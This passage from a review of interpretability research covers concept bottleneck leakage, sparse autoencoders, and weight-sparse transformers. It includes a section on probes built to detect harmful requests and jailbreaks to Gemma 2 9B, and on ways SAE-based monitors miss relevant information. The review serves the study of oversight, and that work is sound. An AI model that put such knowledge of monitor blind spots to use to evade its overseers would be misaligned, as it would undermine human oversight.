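3. The concept loss rises, because the scores are further from 1, but only to about 0.17 (the average of −ln 0.95 and −ln 0.75). With λ = 1, the total loss has fallen from 1 to 0.17, so training favours the second code.
4. Anyone who reads the scores still sees "spurs: yes" for every one of these knees, which is correct. The narrowing is in the decimals.

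A higher λ discourages this code, but a head with larger weights could use 0.99 and 0.97 in the same way. The narrowing is re-encoded under the name of a different concept.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by giving X-ray models one concept at a time. A head that received the concept's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, and the best nearly matched a joint model with all ten concepts, which had an error of 0.42. One concept can't contain that much information about the grade, so the joint models' concept scores must have carried additional information. Independent and sequential models did about as well as the head with the true value, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only safe method.

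Concept scores can carry extra information even without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images included no fours or fives, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". They then fixed the encoder and trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones using the two scores. The head should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%. Each score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between having the concept and not having it, and that distance varies with the digit's shape. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images vary most, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

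Mahinpei and colleagues also tested models that lacked a concept they needed. In a synthetic task, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the models had concepts only for the signs of the first two. Those signs differ half the time, and then the third number determines the label. A network given the two true signs scored 0.875 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a joint bottleneck with the same two concepts scored 0.999. Each of the bottleneck's two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number, at about 0.75. An extra unlabelled unit, meant to hold the missing concept, did not reliably learn it. In a separate test on digits, making the concept scores uncorrelated did not stop leakage, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

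Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage into a concept as

I(score; label) − I(true concept; label),

where I is mutual information. In the synthetic task, the true sign of one number carries 0.19 bits about the label, so a score that carries more is leaking. A second measure does the same for pairs of concepts. These two measures predicted how models respond to corrections better than earlier measures did. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the biopsy concepts, so the model may hide signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change what the head takes to be the evidence of spread.

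### Closing the leak

The most direct fix is to train the parts independently and round every score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that on synthetic data, rounding brought accuracy down from a high level to nearly 50%, as expected when the concepts carry no information about the label. But independent training also lowers performance on real tasks because, as *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains, the encoder and the head can't adapt to each other. Rounding isn't a complete fix either, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries, could together describe digit images surprisingly well.

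Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training objective requires each score to contain its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. They add a third term to the loss, which penalises any information in the score about the input beyond the concept's true value. For a yes-or-no concept, this pulls the score towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. Score variation among images with the same true value, which carries the leaked information, then raises the loss. With these fixed values, a user also knows exactly what to enter when correcting a concept, whereas Koh and colleagues had to pick a typical high or low score for the birds.

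*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the scores with captions. An existing multimodal model captions the image, and a separately built classifier takes the captions as input, so training the classifier can't change what the captions contain.

All these designs, if they succeed, limit the model's accuracy when the named concepts don't determine the answer. The bottleneck discards the rest of the relevant information, and no head can recover it.

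### Concept embeddings

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, tried to avoid that cost by giving each concept a list of numbers instead of one score. For concept i, the network computes two lists from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. The head receives the mixture

p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻.

To correct the concept, a person sets p to 1 or 0, and the head receives the matching list. During training, the researchers replaced p with the true value a quarter of the time, so the head would learn to respond to corrections.

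The embedding models matched or beat ordinary networks on five tasks. In a face-recognition task with only six concepts for 256 classes, they were about 5 percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. Simulated human corrections also improved the models, and a few wrong corrections did little harm. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concluded that the method no longer requires trading accuracy for interpretability.

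Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own pictures suggest a less favourable reading. In the embedding for "has white wings", birds with and without white wings form two clusters, but within each cluster, birds of the same species lie close together. They take this as a sign that the embedding captures richer meaning. Parisini and colleagues consider it leakage by design and argue that these models still face the trade-off and favour accuracy. Their argument is stronger for someone inspecting the model, who sees only p, while the head receives a whole list of numbers that varies from image to image and partly identifies the species. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage into the concepts of 0.098 for an embedding model and 0.052 for a plain bottleneck, though each figure comes from a single training run.

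### A side channel for what the concepts miss

Another repair is a hybrid model, which passes the head some unlabelled numbers along with the concept scores to carry the missing information. Koh and colleagues had already noted that the unlabelled numbers may also encode the concepts, in which case correcting a concept score leaves a contradictory copy in place. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found in 2022 that corrections had little effect on hybrid models.

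*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) returned to hybrids with a different training loss. The loss also counts the error the head makes when given the true value of every concept, so the head has to learn to use the concept scores. On the bird photographs, a hybrid with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers identified 73.3% of the birds, while an independent bottleneck with the same 22 concepts identified 47.6%. The two recognised the concepts about equally well, and the hybrid now improved when its concept scores were corrected.

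Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such leakage is benign. He reasons that 22 concepts can't account for 200 species, so both models explain their answers only in part, and one may as well choose the accurate model. He also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the independent bottleneck shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent bottlenecks share. The hybrid therefore uses the concepts in a similar way, but it may rely on them less, because five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones. Much of the hybrid's extra accuracy must come through those small weights.

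He also overlooks a difference between the two models in his argument about partial explanations. The independent bottleneck's concepts determine the model's answer, even though they don't fully determine the species. A reader who knows the scores and weights can therefore work out the answer, even when it is wrong. To do this for the hybrid, the reader would also need the 500 unlabelled numbers.

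In practice, people will correct only a few concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested this with 80 sets of 50 bird concepts, correcting each set in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly lowered the average error. But in 91.2% of the orders, it was at some point higher than with no corrections. Verghese and colleagues suggest that the head learns to combine particular mistakes in the scores with particular values of the unlabelled numbers, so correcting only the score produces a combination the head was not trained on.

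They added a penalty for every training case in which one more correction raises the loss:

max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it).

The new penalty reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. The harm was already small without it. The largest rise in loss along an order averaged 0.0054 before the penalty and 0.0004 after. But Verghese and colleagues proved that corrections can do unlimited damage even when Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage hold almost exactly. The conditions are that the unlabelled numbers contain everything the concepts miss, and that each concept's score contains that concept's own information.

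### Language models with a concept layer

Predicting text depends on far more information than anyone could list as concepts, so a strict bottleneck would discard too much of it. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes hybrids that add an unlabelled pathway and use training penalties to keep concept information out of that pathway.

The largest test so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extracted free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a model to label over a trillion tokens with these concepts. Steerling-8B's concept layer sits just before the last step, where the model scores each possible token. The layer splits the representation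 into a part built from named concepts, an unlabelled part and a remainder. Because the last step is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the parts' contributions, and a user can strengthen or suppress a concept by editing its contribution.

Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. That comparison can't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training. Madsen and colleagues therefore also trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. The layer made performance slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Larger models also recognised the concepts more accurately, and more of each prediction passed through the named concepts. In Steerling-8B, the layer makes up 4% of the parameters.

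These results are much better than the bird experiments would suggest, probably largely because the unlabelled part lets the model keep information that has no name. The exact sum shows how much the part labelled with a concept added to a token's score, but it doesn't rule out leakage, because that part may still contain information beyond that concept.

### When a machine's concept matches a person's

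Marconato and colleagues describe a test for whether a label fits. Imagine a person with a set of knobs, one for each concept they understand, such as an object's size or colour. The person turns one knob at a time and watches the model's coordinates. They can give a coordinate the name of a knob if two conditions hold:

- While that knob stays still, the coordinate doesn't change, whatever happens to the other knobs.
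- As the knob turns up, the coordinate on average always rises or always falls.

The first condition is disentanglement. The second excludes codes that are disentangled but confusing, such as a size coordinate that is 2 for small, 3 for medium and 1 for large. If the concepts influence each other, the model's coordinates must do so in the same way. For example, heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so changing the temperature coordinate should also change the colour coordinate.

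Marconato and colleagues proved that a coordinate that meets these conditions can't leak. The "is a 4" score fails the first condition, because it varied even though the true value was "no" for every image. Accurate concept labels don't guarantee a match either. Suppose an encoder learns shape and size from images where the figure is always in the centre. If figures later appear near the corners, the shape and size scores may reveal where they are, because the encoder never learned to ignore position.

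Readers of a leaky bottleneck can still trust a score as an estimate of its concept, as far as its measured accuracy allows. But they can't conclude that the model gave its answer because of that concept, even if the score has a large weight. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that a score for "increased tremors" might predict Parkinson's disease well in a dataset where tremors do not. Readers also can't assume that correcting a wrong score will improve the answer.

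With some labelled examples, the reader can check how much the extra information matters. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as a model's accuracy beyond the best achievable from the true concepts. This excess must come from information outside the labelled concepts, and Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using it as a sign that the list of concepts needs additions. A low leakage score is less informative, since one model in *Measuring What Matters* scored almost zero because it predicted the task label directly from the image, without using its concepts.

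## Sparse autoencoders: readable features against useful ones

A concept bottleneck requires a list of concepts before training starts. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers instead fit a large dictionary of features to the activations of a trained language model, then work out what each feature stands for. This leaves the language model and its performance unchanged. But describing the activations in terms of these features may lose information, and features that are easy to read may be of little use for detecting or changing what the model does.

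### Three features in two dimensions

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to read because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the model has to keep track of three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is about cooking and whether it contains a date. It can give them three directions, 120 degrees apart:

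- French: (1, 0)
- cooking: (−0.5, 0.87)
- date: (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. For a text that is only French, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. For a French text about cooking, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features look half as strong as they are. If all three features are present, their directions cancel to (0, 0), which is also the activation when none is present.

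Suppose three features share two neurons, and errors occur when two or more of the features appear in the same text. If each feature independently occurs in 5% of texts, this happens in only 0.7% of them. Giving two features a neuron each and dropping the third would cause an error in 5% of texts. If each feature occurred in half of all texts, both arrangements would fail half the time. Superposition therefore suits rare features. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), features that are frequent or important, or that must be read with little error, tend to get cleaner directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks whose features settled into regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedrons, but cautions that this geometry may be partly specific to the toy model.

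The arrangement works for the task because the overlaps rarely matter, but a person who sees the first neuron at −0.5 can't tell from it alone whether that means cooking or a date. The network usually discards nothing and re-encodes the features as directions that don't line up with the neurons.

### How an SAE rewrites activations

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a longer list z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from z:

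z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one feature in the dictionary, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_i|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. Many newer SAEs replace the second term with a hard rule, such as keeping only the K largest entries. In the example above, an SAE that had learned the three directions would turn (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 1, 0), and a reader would see "cooking".

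The penalty guarantees that the reconstruction error, x − x̂, isn't zero. If a single feature is present with strength s, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.1 or less comes out as 0.

Sparsity can also make a feature misleading. Every text about dogs is about animals, so an SAE can use one fewer active feature by building "animal" into the "dog" feature. The "animal" feature then stays at zero for dogs. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) call this absorption and warn against assuming that information is absent because its feature is inactive. They also recommend that researchers who edit a feature add only the change, W_dec(z′ − z), to the original activation,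 so that reconstruction error doesn't get mixed up with the effect of the edit.

Nobody can check tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers automate the prediction test from the first section. A language model writes a description of a feature based on texts that activate it. A language model then uses only that description to predict which of a new set of texts activate the feature. The automated interpretability score is usually the share of correct predictions.

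### Probes on features and probes on activations

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAE features help detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open language model. They expected features to help most on unfamiliar data. An ordinary (dense) linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do so.

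The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked how many words it contained. The out-of-distribution set used other collections of prompts, new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as repeating it in capitals. Smith and colleagues scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

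The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training set and 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. A probe on about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse than the dense probe on out-of-distribution prompts. The researchers had predicted the reverse. Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap.

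Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the reconstruction x̂. These scored 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower out of distribution (0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE). Smith and colleagues concluded that the SAE discards relevant information. The reconstruction evidently keeps enough information to classify familiar prompts, but some of the information that would generalize to new jailbreaks is missing, or at least a linear probe can no longer detect it. An overseer who still has the original activations loses no information.

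In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested many more tasks. They collected 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or a headline ran on the front page. They created four difficult conditions: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data. For the first two, they tried several kinds of probe and kept the one that did best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options gave no meaningful improvement on average. For the other two, where the validation data would mislead, they compared an SAE probe with logistic regression on the activations, and the SAE probe again had no advantage.

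Their probes worked better with less sparse SAEs and with more features per probe. Both changes make a probe harder to read.

A good description of an SAE feature can still mislead. A feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. An overseer who trusted the label would therefore miss mentions of living rooms in French text.

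An earlier study by Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Its SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues took the same approach on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time instead of 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% once the competing probes could also use the whole text.

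### Readability and steering

Researchers also use SAE features for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations to change the model's output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more readable features steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), using five SAE designs at six levels of sparsity, and gave each SAE an automated interpretability score.

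To steer with a feature, they replaced x with x + α·m·v, where v is the feature's direction, m is a typical scale such as the feature's highest activation, and α sets the strength. A language model then gave the output three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent answer that omits the concept scores zero.

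Across all 90 SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs:

| Features active per token (approx.) | Rank correlation |
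|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first correlation is clearly different from zero. The rows also mix the three language models, so differences between the models may explain some of the pattern. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B to 0.46 for Qwen. Four of the five SAE designs had correlations between 0.32 and 0.42, and the fifth had −0.20.

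Wang and colleagues suspected that many features, readable or not, have little effect on the output. So they ranked features by how much amplifying each one sharpened or flattened the model's next-token predictions, and steered with the best group from each SAE. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B, all still low on a scale that goes up to 2.

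After this selection they report a correlation of −0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero, and conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. That conclusion is too strong, because this correlation is between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage *gain* from the selection, not its steering score afterwards. An SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain. The result shows that interpretability doesn't predict which SAEs benefit from the selection, but the more interpretable SAEs could still steer better after it.

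Steering doesn't require an SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. One method computes the average activation for texts in that language, subtracts the average for other texts, and steers with the difference. It scored 84.5 when applied to the activations directly and 42.3 when applied through SAE features. The two versions used different layers, so the gap may not be due entirely to the SAE.

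### Readable features from random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the standard scores distinguish a meaningful dictionary from an arbitrary one. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. As in real data, some features were far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

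This is a problem for oversight, because a dangerous behaviour may well correspond to a rare feature. However, the artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real ones.

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues built handicapped SAEs for comparison. In one kind, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction (a cosine of at least 0.8). On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the random baselines came close to ordinary SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with few features (0.69 against 0.72). They also did about as well (0.73 against 0.72) on a test of editing facts, which tries to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak.

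Training could still change the near-random directions substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its own length. That is large in this model's 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the SAEs did noticeably worse, with editing scores between 0.57 and 0.62 and 58% of the variance explained, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE.

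Even so, when the encoder was completely random, about 30% of the features had interpretability scores above 0.7. A high score means that a description can capture what the texts activating a feature have in common, but the language model may not use that feature. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores rather than a judgment on SAEs.

Smith and colleagues had pointed out another weakness in the same score. An SAE would have excellent average interpretability if most of its features each responded to one particular pair of words, even if a few unreadable features that were always active did most of the reconstruction. They recommend weighting each feature by how often it is active.

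### Which information the dictionary keeps

Two SAEs can be equally sparse and reconstruct equally well but lose different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) gives an example with two coordinates, in which one reconstruction has an error only in the first coordinate and the other has an equal error only in the second. Both score the same on the usual measures, but a probe that depends on the first coordinate works perfectly when the error is in the second and badly when it is in the first.

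Deshpande therefore added a term to the SAE's loss that penalises the difference between the predictions of linear probes fitted to the original activations and those of probes refitted to the reconstruction. On GPT-2 small, this reduced the average distortion of the probes' predictions by 10.6% to 11.4% in three runs, without increasing the reconstruction error. So some of what an ordinary SAE loses can be kept at the same sparsity. However, individual features did not become more useful. On Pythia-160M, another small model, probes limited to five features did very slightly worse with the new loss.

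Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, blame the dictionaries. They start with a weakness of linear probes under superposition. For the French text about cooking, dot products gave 0.5 for each feature, but a method that searches for the fewest features that add up to (0.5, 0.87) finds French and cooking, both at full strength. They estimate that if 100 out of a million concepts are active at once, such a search can recover them from about 920 dimensions, while linear reading needs about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000 dimensions.

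An SAE's encoder approximates such a search in a single step. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with a full search for every input. On artificial data, the full search still failed with the SAE's dictionary because many of the learned directions were wrong. With the true dictionary, it succeeded almost perfectly, even on new combinations of features. On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, a full search with a dictionary learned by a different method gave better probes than the raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat one common type of SAE on all eight datasets.

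SAE features could be better than the activations for detection even though they contain no more information, because computation can make information usable, as with the deciphered messages in the first section. The Pythia result matters because a common argument against SAEs is that the lack of extra information rules this out. It isn't yet clear that anyone can learn a good enough dictionary for a large model.

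### Looking for what nobody has named

Smith and colleagues did find SAEs useful for checking their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions. They removed differences like this before running the comparison, so the dense probe's near-perfect score depended partly on what they had learned from the SAE.

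Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes using SAE features to find flaws in two datasets. A feature that responded to ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, and those labels were often wrong. In another dataset, a punctuation feature showed that text by ChatGPT usually ended in a full stop, while text by people often ended in a space. But they could also find both flaws with an ordinary probe, by looking at the sentences where it conflicted with the labels or the tokens it responded to most. An SAE's remaining advantage is that it lists many separate features, whereas a probe gives one direction that may mix several.

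Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the DeepMind test when discussing its results. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with every feature understandable and nothing missing, might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the test therefore measures whether classifiers benefit from using few concepts, and is weak evidence of how well SAEs break activations down into understandable parts. He thinks a fairer test would let a person read the features and remove the ones that shouldn't influence the answer. His own group had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender, removing the gender features without needing data that separated gender from profession. Marks acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words was later found to work well on the same task.

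Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept. In a separate comment, another reader suggested that the model's own concept may differ slightly from the one behind the labels. A feature for the model's concept would then predict the model's behaviour better but be worse at detecting what people call harmful. The DeepMind test scored the features against people's labels and not against the model's behaviour, so it can't show whether this is the case.

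Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, try to reconcile the good and bad results. They argue that the tasks where SAEs do badly start with a concept someone has already named, such as harmful intent or the Golden Gate Bridge. In AxBench, a test with 500 such concepts, asking the model to mention the concept steered it better than SAE features did. SAEs do better when the researcher is trying to discover the concept.

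For example, researchers studied how a language model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of the first line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further experiments confirmed this. In another study, some of the researchers behind the position paper used SAE features to generate hypotheses about which properties of news headlines attract readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than using topic models or asking a language model directly. A feature that misses some cases does less harm here, because researchers can check the suggested concept in the data without relying on the feature.

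The distinction fits most of the results so far, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best way to find unknown concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers wrote in the same discussion that methods that need fewer resources, including some that don't need access to a model's activations, might work just as well for generating hypotheses. Marks reported, for example, that searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative to SAEs in an exercise where teams had to discover what was wrong with a model.

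## Language models trained with mostly zero weights

Researchers can train a language model to be easier to read, rather than fitting an SAE to it after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing nearly all of a model's weights to be zero. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, so training can easily spread one concept over many neurons or store several concepts in superposition. Both are harder when each neuron has only a few connections.

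### The training rule and the tasks

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. If they kept two weights out of four, for example, (0.9, −0.05, −0.4, 0.02) would become (0.9, 0, −0.4, 0). A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. The share of weights kept fell gradually during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, but less strictly, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

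To measure inspectability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, it has to close a string with the same kind of quote mark that opened it. In another, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested.

For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that can do it, which they call a circuit. Its nodes are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a block reads from or writes to the list of numbers that passes between blocks. Its edges are the nonzero weights that connect these nodes. A pruning algorithm finds the circuit as follows:

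1. It gives every node a switch. Switching a node off freezes its activation at the average over the training data, so the node no longer carries information about the input.
2. It adjusts the switches to reduce the sum of the task loss and a penalty for each node left on.
3. It keeps the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which is the loss of a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 86%.

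The score is the number of edges in the circuit, averaged over the tasks. A smaller circuit counts as easier to inspect.

### How one model closes a string

The circuit for quote marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on attention, which lets a token collect information from earlier tokens. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token and copies the earlier tokens' values in proportion to how well their keys match the query.

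1. Near the input, one neuron is positive at an opening quote mark of either kind.
2. A second neuron is positive at a double quote mark and negative at a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query is a constant, so the head always looks for the opening quote mark, and it copies the type to the end of the string.
4. A positive value makes the model predict a double quote mark, and a negative value a single one.

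The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task. They interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each.

Gao and colleagues tested their understanding of the circuit for nested lists by using it to predict the model's errors. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full, unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list also caused the sparse model to close the list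 twice. However, the circuit's main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

### What sparsity costs

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues deleted a circuit from the full model, the model did much worse on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

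With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made circuits smaller and also improved predictions.

This frontier doesn't account for computation. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both in training and in use. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this can perform about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip, but they are inefficient when the nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues think this gap is too fundamental for sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency, so they don't expect anyone to train frontier models this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity,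 and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made circuits larger.

Some nodes still mix several concepts, especially in harder tasks, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size captures only part of what makes a model understandable. They also replaced each node's activation with one of two values, to see whether only its being on or off mattered. At a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights tended to be less affected, though the results were noisy. The sparsest models may therefore have the smallest circuits without having the simplest nodes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts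 of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

### Small circuits that mislead

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on short stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks, but only some of them did on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several tests suggested they were unfaithful, meaning they didn't match what the full model computes.

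In one test, Drori invented a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" if the start of the sentence has a male name and "when" if it has a female name. Pruning only switches nodes off, so it shouldn't find a circuit for a task the model never learned. But it found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

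Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have used the first name. Yet many of the circuits from 77 successful pruning runs were wrong almost every time on those sentences. Someone who correctly understood one of these circuits would therefore have been mistaken about how the model chose the pronoun.

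Pruning searches for small circuits with low loss, and it can find them by deleting nodes whose removal happens to push the output towards the right answer. Coherence scores for topics had a similar problem. Drori's version of pruning may be more prone to it than the original, because it set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average value. Drori notes that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but that these might have had around 100 nodes even for matching a pronoun to a name. The results are evidence against the pruning method, but Drori draws no conclusion from them about sparse training.

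### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They set a single weight to zero, recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters. A rule might be "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

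To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a rule to count as good, restoring the weight there had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. The rule could apply to at most half of all positions, and it had to keep working on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
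|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from OpenAI) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories (from Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories (from Drori) | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same text. In the OpenAI model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights. Each weight got its own rule, and several of the rules distinguish numbers by how many digits they have.

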